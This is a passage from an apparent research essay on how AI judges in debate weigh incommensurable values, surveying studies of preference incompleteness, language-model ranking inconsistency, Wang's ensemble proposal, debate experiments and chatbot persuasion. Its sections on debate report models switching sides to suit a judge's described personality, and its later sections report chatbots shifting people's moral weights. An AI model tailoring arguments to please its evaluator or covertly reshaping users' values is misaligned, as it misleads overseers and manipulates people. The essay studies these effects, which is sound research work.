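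This is good evidence that people resent the question, but weaker evidence that they cannot rank the options, because most who disapproved of hesitation plainly thought the boy should come first. Their outrage also doesn't show that a life outweighs any sum of money, since a hospital could use a million dollars to save other patients. If someone pointed this out, the choice would look more like the one between two boys. A debater could describe a policing budget as a choice between money and lives or between some lives and others, and both descriptions might be accurate.

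### What a forced choice leaves out

When an experiment makes people choose between every pair of options, their preferences will always look complete, with no unranked pairs, because they can't decline to choose. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of someone who picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. This person may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily from two unranked options, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over, but the recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

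Repeating the question helps only a little, because a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone is indifferent. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak's 1959 warning that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Suppose a judge picks the patrols over the 85-assault cameras, those cameras over the 80-assault ones, and the 80-assault cameras over the patrols. On this reading, the judge is indifferent among all three, including between preventing 85 assaults and preventing 80 at no extra cost.

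*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports a better experiment, in which 138 people could choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most behaved approximately as if they were maximising a utility function, and most showed at least one genuine indifference, typically more than three. So the standard theory describes choices among ordinary goods fairly well once people can say that two things are equally good. But someone might also choose two items without ranking them at all, so the method needs a further test to distinguish this from indifference.

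Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) tested whether people have complete preferences in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*. Participants chose between a bet with known odds and a bet whose odds they could not know, or let a random device decide. The known odds improved in small steps. Someone with complete preferences could be indifferent at one step at most, because any further improvement should make them prefer the bet with known odds. Many participants left the choice to the device at several steps in a row.

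This is the small-improvement test with real decisions, and the result is strong evidence against simple indifference, but it does not show that the bets were unranked. Some people may like randomising between a known and an unknown risk because it protects them against the worst case, which Cettolin and Riedl treat as a rival explanation. The bets also differ in what people know about them, so the result may not apply to choices where everyone accepts the facts and only the values conflict.

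People's answers can also fail to fit the model of a judge with a range of rates. Each rate from 2 to 6 ranks the options without cycles, so the comparisons on which all the rates agree cannot form a cycle either. But *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, finds both incompleteness and cycles in the same data. Economists have models that allow one or the other, and some have shown that allowing both is coherent in principle, but nobody has yet built and tested a standard model that does. A range of rates may therefore make human judges look more consistent than the evidence supports.

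### Letting people edit their weights

If people's choices are poor evidence of the weights they give to different considerations, a system could show them the weights it has inferred and ask whether those weights are right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tried this with 450 people judging everyday moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films.

A language model first wrote reasons for and against many options, grouped those reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy or adherence to tradition, and scored the options on each one. Each participant then made 20 choices between two options. A statistical model used these choices to estimate a list of ten weights, θ. In this model, the probability of choosing the first option is σ(θ · *u*), where *u* lists how much the two options differ on each dimension and σ turns any number into a probability.

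After each choice, some participants saw three short statements about what the choice seemed to reveal, and could keep or remove each one. Others could change each statement on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers turned these answers into a second list of weights, θ̄, and added a penalty of

(μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

to the estimate. The larger μ is, the more the final weights follow what people said about themselves rather than what they chose.

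| How participants gave feedback | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change each statement on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The figures are the percentage-point improvements in the model's predictions of unseen choices when feedback was added to the same ten dimensions. The −0.7 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Choosing sensible dimensions mattered more than feedback. Without feedback, the ten named dimensions beat ten random ones by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Feedback helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

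In both experiments, people preferred the summaries that took account of their edits. This was true even of the film group whose edits did not improve the predictions, although the summaries they saw used cruder settings than the ones behind the accuracy figures. A judge's approval of a summary of their own weights therefore does not show that the summary predicts their verdicts. The summary could still better describe what they want to value, since people may disown some of their past choices.

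The method could be useful in a debate because a judge could see that their verdicts imply a rate of 5 and object to it. But it always produces one exact list of weights. A participant could say that privacy mattered little to them but had no way to say that two actions were unranked. The method therefore removes some errors from forced choices but keeps their main limitation.

### One model, several rankings

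Language models give inconsistent verdicts too, and researchers usually treat the inconsistency as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice in a moral dilemma about a runaway car, which of two US cities was bigger and which of two radioactive isotopes lasted longer. Each set had 50 items, and each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four different wordings.

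If a judge has a single ranking and independent noise, the verdicts should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A judge who draws a fresh rate between 2 and 6 for every verdict breaks this rule. The 85-assault cameras beat the 80-assault ones every time, and the 80-assault ones beat the patrols 62.5% of the time. Under the rule, the 85-assault cameras should beat the patrols every time, but they win only about 68% of the time.

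Nearly all combinations of model and task broke the rule by more than a single ranking could explain, and some produced cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each verdict, it selects ranking *k* with probability π*ₖ* and then picks item *i* over item *j* with probability

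α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) σ(θ*ᵢₖ* − θ*ⱼₖ*),

where θ*ᵢₖ* is item *i*'s score in that ranking and α*ₖ* is the chance of answering at random. This predicted held-out comparisons as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. The biggest gains were on the moral dilemmas and the isotopes.

On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe the verdicts of Google's Gemma 4 31B. It favored sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Describing the verdicts of a large group of people took about three rankings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's, while another, with 26%, favored sparing doctors and executives instead. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's verdicts took nearly five, but the fit allowed at most five, and the method was less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

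The results for cities are a good reason for caution about reading these rankings as different moral outlooks inside one model. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the US, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, even though Denver's population is a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and speak of plural values only in the moral and aesthetic tasks, but the statistics look the same in both. They also acknowledge that nobody has independently checked whether the rankings correspond to anything inside the models, and that correlated noise could produce similar patterns.

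The experiment gives strong evidence against a single ranking with independent noise, but much weaker evidence that a model weighs values in several coherent ways. The first finding alone is important for training, because an AI judge with an average rate of 4 may be applying a rate of 3 to one case and 5 to the next, and the average will not show this.

### A completeness test that a coin would pass

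Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, appear to find the opposite. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. Preferences were nearly complete for most models and almost free of cycles.

All twelve models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster described each model's choices with the formula

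*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The second has 7 points more return, but its risk term is 544 rather than 125, so the break-even β is 7/419, or about 0.017. The models' estimates ran from about 0.003 to 0.011, so the formula favours the second portfolio for all of them. On closer pairs, the models would disagree.

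These trade-offs are surprisingly orderly, but the completeness score cannot detect a pair of portfolios that a model does not rank. The models had to answer with a single token, A or B, and the score was the probability of giving one of those answers, so it measures whether a model follows the instruction to choose. A model that picked A or B at random would score a perfect 1. The lowest score, 0.758 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, means that about a quarter of the probability went to other tokens, which is no evidence that the model found the portfolios hard to rank.

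Another of their tests shows that a forced choice can mislead. They asked each model to choose between two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. Nine of the twelve models put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one label, so anyone who saw only the answers would infer a strong preference. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two, sometimes drastically.

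Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by swapping the labels, and they point out that a biased choice between two identical portfolios costs nothing. The bias is more worrying in a judge of policies, because when neither plan is better, the order in which the debaters speak could decide the verdict, and the answer would still look confident. However, the models in this experiment had no chance to reason before answering, and a judge who thinks about the debate first might behave differently.

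### Questions that the stated preferences leave open

A fairer test would let the model say that there is no answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences and asked what followed from them. Some questions had a definite answer, but the lists did not contain enough information to answer others.

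Suppose someone ranks 21 items and must choose between a bundle with only their first choice and a bundle with the other 20. The ranking doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how much better the first item is. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when the other bundle had 20 items, and they rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. A judge makes the same mistake by concluding that, since safety matters more than liberty, any gain in safety outweighs any loss of liberty.

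The models failed in different ways when asked to find a chain of preferences connecting two items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when no chain existed. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open model OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and called the items incomparable when a chain did exist. Stopping early also helped them score well on questions where no chain existed, so those scores overstate how well they recognize incomparable items.

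Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several options helped overall. On the chain questions, it made Gemini better at spotting undetermined cases but led Claude to choose that option even when there was enough information. Letting the models write code eliminated the errors from long lists, but they got every undetermined bundle comparison wrong because they built the same assumption into their code.

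These questions are about logic, so they have right answers, and newer models may do better on them. They do not test whether a model can recognise that two values have no exact exchange rate. But that task is harder, and a judge who cannot see that a ranking leaves a question open is very unlikely to manage it. The results also suggest that adding "undetermined" to the permitted verdicts in a debate would not be enough, since a judge can choose it when the question has an answer or fail to choose it when the question is open.

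### Should a person make the hard choices?

Goodman thinks there is a more basic problem than any of these errors. He starts from Chang's claim that some options are on a par. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Numbers can only be greater, smaller or equal, so they cannot represent parity. He concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices, and that this limit is philosophical as well as technical.

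Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for a job would do it well, and an algorithm has no other information about them. Scores of 0.6 for each man and 0.4 for each woman are accurate for both groups, but a good female candidate gets a lower score than a good male one. Giving everyone 0.5 removes that gap but makes the scores inaccurate. Goodman cites a result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that fairness conditions like these are generally incompatible. He holds that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one.

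The example shows that someone has to choose a definition, but not that the definitions are on a par. One could be better for hiring even though no algorithm can satisfy them all. The argument about numbers also has a gap, because training with a single reward does not by itself force a system to rank every pair of options. An objective function scores the system's *answers*, and it can give the top score to "undetermined" without assigning any number to the cameras or the patrols.

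Goodman also doubts that AI can learn what people value by watching them, because people partly create their reasons when they choose. He even calls inconsistency a mark of agency. That seems too generous to the people in the road-safety experiment. They gave different values for a human life because of the form of the question, not because they had committed to those values, and most would probably have been embarrassed to learn this.

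According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued in a talk at Oxford in February 2025 that AI designers make two mistakes about values. They replace values with measurable proxies, such as a job candidate's similarity to existing staff, and they assume that one option is always better than the other or equal to it. A machine can predict which option someone facing a hard choice would commit to, but in her view the prediction can't replace the commitment, because only the commitment creates a reason to choose that option. She concluded that AI systems should recognise hard choices and bring in a person.

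In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 article in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, an interviewer objected that if the options are on a par, it should do little harm for AI to pick one. Chang answered with the example of parents who steer their child into a good career, a good marriage and a good city. None of these choices is irrational, but the child ends up living the parents' version of their life.

This is a good answer for personal decisions, and a stronger one when one system makes the same pick for millions of people. It is less convincing for public decisions, because an official who commits to the cameras is, like the parents, deciding for other people. There may be good reasons to want an official to decide, such as being able to vote them out, but those reasons do not depend on parity. If the plans have a hidden ranking, handing the decision to a person helps only if that person is more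 likely to find it.

Handing decisions to a human is also impractical when they are frequent or must be made quickly. Wang points out that a driving system may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk, and that returning control to the driver each time would be dangerous.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, agree with Chang that robots can't create reasons by committing. They also worry that robots may have trouble recognising parity. A system can learn people's heights and work out every comparison from them, but if parity isn't transitive, the training data might have to describe pairs of options, and 50 policies would make 1,225 pairs. They note too that value rarely rises in proportion to anything a machine can measure. For example, a tenth car is worth much less to its owner than the first.

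### An ensemble of judges

Wang criticises both Goodman and Chang for not saying which kinds of AI they mean or offering a way to build anything better. He divides the difficulty into two problems. The identification problem is that current AI agents can't tell when options are unranked. The resolution problem is that, even if they could, they could come to prefer one option only by picking arbitrarily.

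The identification problem comes from how engineers handle several objectives at once. One method gives each objective a weight and adds up the results, so every pair of options gets a ranking or a tie. The other method, Pareto optimisation, removes only the dominated options. In one study of liver transplants, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, discarded the dominated ones and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But the remaining options need not be hard to rank. Cameras that prevented 80 assaults and caused one extra wrongful stop would remain alongside the patrols, although choosing between the two is easy.

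Measuring how unsure a system is doesn't solve the problem either. A system might divide its probability evenly between two plans because they are equal, because it lacks information or because they are unranked.

Wang's proposed solution builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea of many permissible rankings. An agent would contain several scoring models with slightly different weights, and would prefer an option only if every model scored it highest. In the camera case, three models could use rates of 2, 4 and 6 stops per assault. If the cameras prevent 80 assaults, the first model scores the patrols higher and the other two score the cameras higher, so the agent reports a hard choice. At 85 assaults the models' rankings still differ, as the small-improvement test requires. At 150, all three score the cameras higher, so the agent chooses the cameras.

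This also answers much of Laitinen and Sahlgren's worry about data. Three rates are enough to produce the pattern in which the patrols are unranked against both camera plans while one camera plan beats the other, without anyone labelling the pairs. Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it. Three problems would need attention:

- The weights have to come from somewhere. With rates of 3, 4 and 5, the ensemble would unanimously choose cameras that prevented 100 assaults, although a judge with a permissible rate of 2 would choose the patrols.
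- Disagreement can mean confusion. Chawla and colleagues found several rankings of city sizes, so an ensemble built from such models might report a hard choice about which of two cities is bigger.
- Agreement can come from a shared bias. If every model leans towards the first option, as most did with identical portfolios, they could unanimously prefer one copy of a plan to the other. Presenting each pair in both orders would expose this.

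Wang insists that the ensemble differs from methods that use a range of weights because nobody knows the correct set. His proposal holds that no single correct set exists. The designers' beliefs differ, but the different weights within each system would produce disagreement about the same cases. The ensemble can therefore identify unranked options without showing why they are unranked, which may be enough for flagging a case to someone else.

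The resolution problem is harder. To resolve a hard choice in Wang's sense, an agent has to change its own objectives through deliberation, as Sartre's student might by becoming someone who puts the war first. Existing systems that adjust their own rewards do so only within rules that people set. Wang is unsure whether AI should go further, since an agent that can revise its objectives may make them dangerous and become harder to understand. He sees a possible case for it when nobody is available to decide, an arbitrary pick seems inappropriate, and people want to hold the agent accountable for its choice. Most philosophers doubt that AI can be accountable in that way.

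### Does the argument apply to language models?

An AI judge would probably be a language model, and Wang admits that his argument about optimisers may not apply to one. A language model predicts text rather than computing a weighted sum to compare Lisbon and Barcelona, and it can easily write that the choice is hard.

His first reply is that the model isn't really choosing. It has no wish to eat seafood or save money, so it is at most an adviser playing the role of someone who decides. This argument does not work well for a judge. We regard a human judge's verdict on how a distant city should police its streets as a choice, even though the judge will not live with the cameras. In debate training, an AI judge's verdict determines which answers the system learns to give, whatever the judge wants.

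Wang also argues that no existing study shows language models identifying unranked options. In studies of their economic behaviour, researchers assume that every pair of options is either ranked or equal, as in Buchanan and Foster's completeness score, and in studies of moral dilemmas they look only for conflicts between principles. He adds that behaviour alone could never settle whether models identify unranked options, because being unranked is a normative idea. But the same objection would apply to studies of people. Cettolin and Riedl also had only behaviour as evidence, and they could still use it to rule out some explanations.

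A developer could train a model to label hard choices as people do. Wang's most persuasive reply is that this is possible in principle but impractical, because few people can reliably distinguish unranked options from equal ones or ones they are unsure about, and a small group of experts would not represent everyone.

It does not show that a language model can't do the task. A judge with an agreed range of rates needs only arithmetic to check whether they all favour the same plan. In the failures that Hosseini and colleagues found, models made unstated assumptions or stopped searching too soon, and better training might correct this.

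Allan McCay, summarising his 2025 article *Apples and oranges*, calls for something like a Turing test of how models handle incommensurable values. The experiments so far suggest that the test should check whether a model chooses the better plan when one is better on every value, treats identical plans alike in either order, and gives definite answers about the sizes of cities. If the model answers "undetermined" when comparing two plans, it should keep that answer when one plan improves slightly but drop it when the improvement is large. Even if a model passed, its range of permissible weights would still come from whoever trained it or wrote its instructions.

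## What happens when AI systems argue about values before a judge?

The judges in the last section's experiments weighed values without hearing anyone argue. A debate adds two systems that are trying to win, which could make the judge's weighting more or less stable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using questions with no agreed answer.

### Debates on 145 questions

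The researchers started with 300 questions. Two hundred described a situation with two possible actions, 50 came from moral and causal scenarios in cognitive science papers, and 50 asked for opinions on contentious matters, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took each model's most common answer as its prior view, then reworded the question and asked again. If any of the four changed its answer, they dropped the question, which left 145.

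Every model then debated every other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, both sides wrote their arguments for a round without seeing the other's. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument and answer it in the same round. The researchers also ran sessions with a single adviser, in which one model argued for one side and the judge asked it questions.

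Before each sequential debate or adviser session, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers had written the description to clash with the model's prior view. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The real judge had no such personality and was only instructed to be objective. Models often switched to the side that the described judge would probably like, but they rarely switched when they read no description.

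This matters in versions of the game where debaters choose their own answers. If both debaters guess that the judge cares mostly about safety, both may answer "cameras", and then nobody will argue for the patrols.

The order of speaking mattered too. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so with an unbiased judge the second speaker should have won about 145 of them. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more than that. The second speaker gets both an extra chance to rebut and the last word, and the experiment does not show which advantage made the difference.

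All four models won more often when they argued for their prior view. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides, it usually rated the one *against* the model's prior view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest this may resemble human lying, which takes more effort than telling the truth and often produces more elaborate stories.

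A simpler explanation is that the AI judge often already agreed with debaters who argued for their own prior views. Many of the questions have an answer that most models would share, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe. A debater defending that answer could win with a plain argument, while a debater on the unpopular side needed more evidence and still lost. Both explanations fit the results, and the researchers could not separate them because they never asked the AI judge for its own answer before the debates.

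### Why did the judge keep choosing the same side?

The judge decided each question many times, after debates between different models. For each question, Carro and colleagues calculated the share of verdicts that went to whichever side won more often. The lowest possible share is 50%, but a judge who tossed a coin every time would score higher than that on average, because one side usually gets ahead by luck. With an even number *n* of independent tosses, the expected share is

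1/2 + C(*n*, *n*/2)/2^(*n*+1),

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *n* verdicts. The last column of the table gives the result.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Judge's agreement with itself | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 8 | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61.3% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58.1% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. The adviser sessions support this. Advisers argued for each side in four of the eight sessions, so a judge who always believed the adviser would have scored 50%. If the judge always agreed with advisers who argued for the side it favoured, a score of 77.7% means that it rejected the other advisers a little more than half the time, even though nobody argued the opposing case.

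But a judge with no prior leaning could also have produced much of this agreement. Some positions are easier to defend, as the researchers acknowledge, and a fair judge would keep finding the better case more convincing. The researchers made this more likely by keeping only questions on which all four debaters gave stable answers. The verdicts were also not all independent, because the judge read each set of arguments twice, in different orders, in simultaneous debates, and some pairs of models repeated the same debate with the same sides in sequential ones.

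A judge can hold a prior belief without giving any value unusual weight. For example, a judge who always says that artificial general intelligence is a threat may be consistently predicting harm, while having no unusual view about how much human survival matters.

The arguments made some difference. In simultaneous debates, each model defended both sides of every question, so a judge who looked only at the side being defended would have given every model a win rate of 50%, but o3 had a win rate of 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. I think the judge's leanings probably decided many of the verdicts, but we can't tell from the experiment how many, or whether those leanings were about values.

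### Models that deliberate with each other

Sometimes there is no separate judge, and the models discuss a question until they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied this in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, using 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had up to four rounds to agree on whether to blame the writer, the other people, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information.

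When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. Against GPT-4.1, Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of debates and Gemini in 41.2%.

When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became easy to influence. If Claude spoke first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 spoke first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each verdict already given in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by 9.2. For Claude, the figure was 1.03, almost no effect. The same model can therefore look stubborn or compliant depending on when each model speaks, and a developer who tested only one format would misjudge it.

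The researchers also had another model label each explanation of a verdict with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that began with a disagreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60% if they ended up agreeing, but by only 6–17% if they did not. When Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts, their explanations often shifted toward values that GPT-4.1 had emphasized, such as personal boundaries.

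New facts can't explain much of this, because both models had read the same post, although they may have made different assumptions about what the writer left out. The models seem instead to have changed how much weight they gave to different values. But a model that switches sides has to give reasons for its new verdict, and it may borrow its opponent's. In that case, its stated values changed only after its verdict did. The labels are also rough, since a human labeller and the model often chose different values for the same explanation.

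### Can an AI change a person's weights?

Several recent experiments show that talking to an AI can change people's moral and political views. It is harder to tell whether people changed how they weigh values or what they believe about the facts.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closest to isolating how people weigh values. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and another that argued from the best overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them again two weeks after that. The dilemmas state what harm an action would do and what it would achieve, so the facts are fixed in advance.

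In half of the dilemmas, the harm serves a greater good, and in the other half it does not. Let *g* be the share of harmful actions a person rejects when there is a greater good, and *h* the share they reject when there isn't. The standard scoring method, called process dissociation, gives each person two scores:

*U* = *h* − *g* and *D* = *g*/(1 − *U*).

*U* measures how much a greater good affects the person's verdicts, and *D* measures how firmly they reject harm when it does not. Someone who rejects 5 of 10 harmful actions that serve a greater good and 9 of 10 that do not has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83.

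Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on *D* and 0.98 on *U*. Two weeks later the differences were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73. This is fairly strong evidence that the chatbots changed people's weights. However, people may doubt that a harmful act would really work as a dilemma describes, and a chatbot could have changed their verdicts by removing that doubt. People also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may just have repeated verdicts they remembered.

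To deal with the problem of memory, a second experiment asked 274 Americans about 11 new policies that the chatbots had not been instructed to discuss. By raising *D*, the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11, including both abortion rights and restrictions on guns. Lyu and colleagues think that people who care more about not breaking moral rules become warier of endorsing any change. The other chatbot raised *U* but had no comparable effect on policy views. These statistical estimates depend on the assumption that the moral scores caused the policy views, so they are weaker evidence than the differences in the scores themselves.

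A chatbot can affect people without arguing for anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. Three-quarters of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

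Compared with reading the summary, the conversations moved people towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. People reported their priorities directly in the questionnaire, so a change in factual beliefs is unlikely to explain the shift. But the researchers did not score which side people took in their advice, and the conversations lasted a few minutes longer than the reading.

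A shift that fades within the hour would do little harm in ordinary life, but it could decide a debate because the judge gives a verdict immediately afterwards. Training on that verdict then makes its effect permanent.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that found longer-lasting changes. Fifty-three people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, and a chatbot then tried to make harsh ratings milder and mild ratings harsher. Harsh ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Mild ratings, which 26 of the participants had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings did not change after neutral conversations. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but the researchers report that this did not explain their results.

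The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot was free to suggest that the relative had hidden talents or that no better candidate existed, so the changes may have partly reflected new beliefs about the facts. Views on how severely to punish people also changed much less consistently, which would be surprising if the chatbot had caused a deep change in values.

### When information does the persuading

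Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate information from values in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A persuader, either a person or o3, knew how three policy proposals would affect outcomes such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The persuader had to convince a second player, who knew only some of these effects, to favor a particular proposal. In one version, the second player was a bot with fixed values, so only new information could sway it. In another, it was a person with assigned values, and in a third it was a person with their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

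When people used their own values, o3 persuaded them in 66% of games. The researchers calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the bot only 12% of the time, and concluded that persuaders were probably changing how people weighed the effects. But this gap of 54 percentage points was only slightly smaller, at 49 points, when people were assigned values. Much of the gap seems to come from how ties were handled. If two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas people could switch as a favour to the persuader. The extra 5 points might reflect a change of weights, but o3 played only 41 games with people who used their own values, so the difference could easily be noise.

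In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues, 707 in all. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, while those told to reframe the issue in terms of people's moral values moved it by less than 8.3. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o and were contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

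If persuasion depends mostly on information, a debater should find it harder to move the judge once the facts are settled. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which an opponent in a debate could exploit. But the experiment does not show that people kept giving their values the same weight. Twenty-five facts about assault victims might change what someone believes about assaults or make assaults seem more important, and either change would raise their agreement rating.

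None of these people heard a second AI argue the other side. The two chatbots that Lyu and colleagues built pushed people in opposite directions, so in a debate their effects might cancel out, or the one that spoke last might win.

### Debates with an answer key

On factual questions, researchers can tell whether a change of mind was an improvement. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific claims as true or false. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, left it roughly unchanged at 60.0%.

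The answer key let the researchers count how often judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In sessions with mainstream judges, this happened 22.9% of the time with an adviser and 8.6% of the time with a debate. The researchers also used the key to check judges' confidence, and found that judges were overconfident in both formats, but less so after a debate.

In their 2026 experiments on scientific developments, Carro and colleagues did measure what judges believed beforehand. A single adviser did not improve human accuracy there either. AI judges were less predictable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a panel, a minority was more likely to switch to the majority's answer when the minority was right than when it was wrong. Without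 an answer key, the two cases would have looked the same, because both ended in agreement.

The same is true of the agreement rates on the 145 subjective questions. If those questions had known answers, 85% agreement could mean the judge was reliably right or reliably wrong. For value questions, that distinction may not exist, so researchers need other measures.

### What can researchers score without a known answer?

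Besides comparing the judge's exchange rate before and after the debate, researchers could have some judges read only the settled facts. This would separate any effect of the arguments from the effect of learning that the cameras would prevent 80 assaults.

Researchers can then swap the debaters and the speaking order. The table gives invented results for two models, X and Y, that debate the camera case many times. Each figure is the share of verdicts in favor of the cameras.

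| | Cameras' side speaks first | Cameras' side speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| X argues for the cameras | 60% | 80% |
| Y argues for the cameras | 40% | 60% |

The cameras win 60% of the time overall. Their win rate is 20 percentage points higher when X argues for them instead of Y, and also 20 points higher when their side speaks second instead of first. Neither the debater nor the speaking order has anything to do with assaults or wrongful stops, so a good format should make both differences small. An experimenter who reported only the 60% would miss these differences and might mistake that figure for a mild preference for the cameras.

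Consistent choices alone don't show that a judge is weighing the competing values. A judge with a steady rate of 4 stops per assault should choose the cameras every time, but so would a judge who likes cameras and ignores the debate. Changing the facts would distinguish the two judges, because only the first would switch to the patrols if the cameras prevented just 40 assaults. Carro and colleagues could have learned a lot about their judge by changing the stakes in each dilemma this way.

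A change in weight should also carry over to similar cases. If a debate persuades a judge to raise the rate from 3 to 5 because assaults leave victims afraid for years, the judge should use a rate close to 5 in another district where victims suffer in the same way. If the judge applies the new rate only to the case that was debated, the judge was probably reacting to how the debaters presented it.

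Finally, researchers could return to the judge two weeks after the debate, present the settled facts again without the arguments, and then show the judge the original verdict and ask whether it still seems right. This would catch the kind of shift that Rahman, Sadek and Desai found, which faded by the next task. It would not catch everything, because the changes that Lyu and colleagues measured lasted at least two weeks, and participants in the study by Teng and colleagues rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one. The judge's endorsement would mean more if the judge had first read the losing side's best case and learned how the winning debater had chosen what to emphasise.

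A judge with a rate of 10 could pass all of these tests, so they can't show that a judge's weights are reasonable.

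## What do courts and climate economics show about arguing over weights?

Constitutional lawyers, climate economists and trial lawyers have argued over weights for decades. Economists who compare present and future welfare share a precise scale, constitutional judges share a rough one, and jurors who set damages for pain have hardly any.

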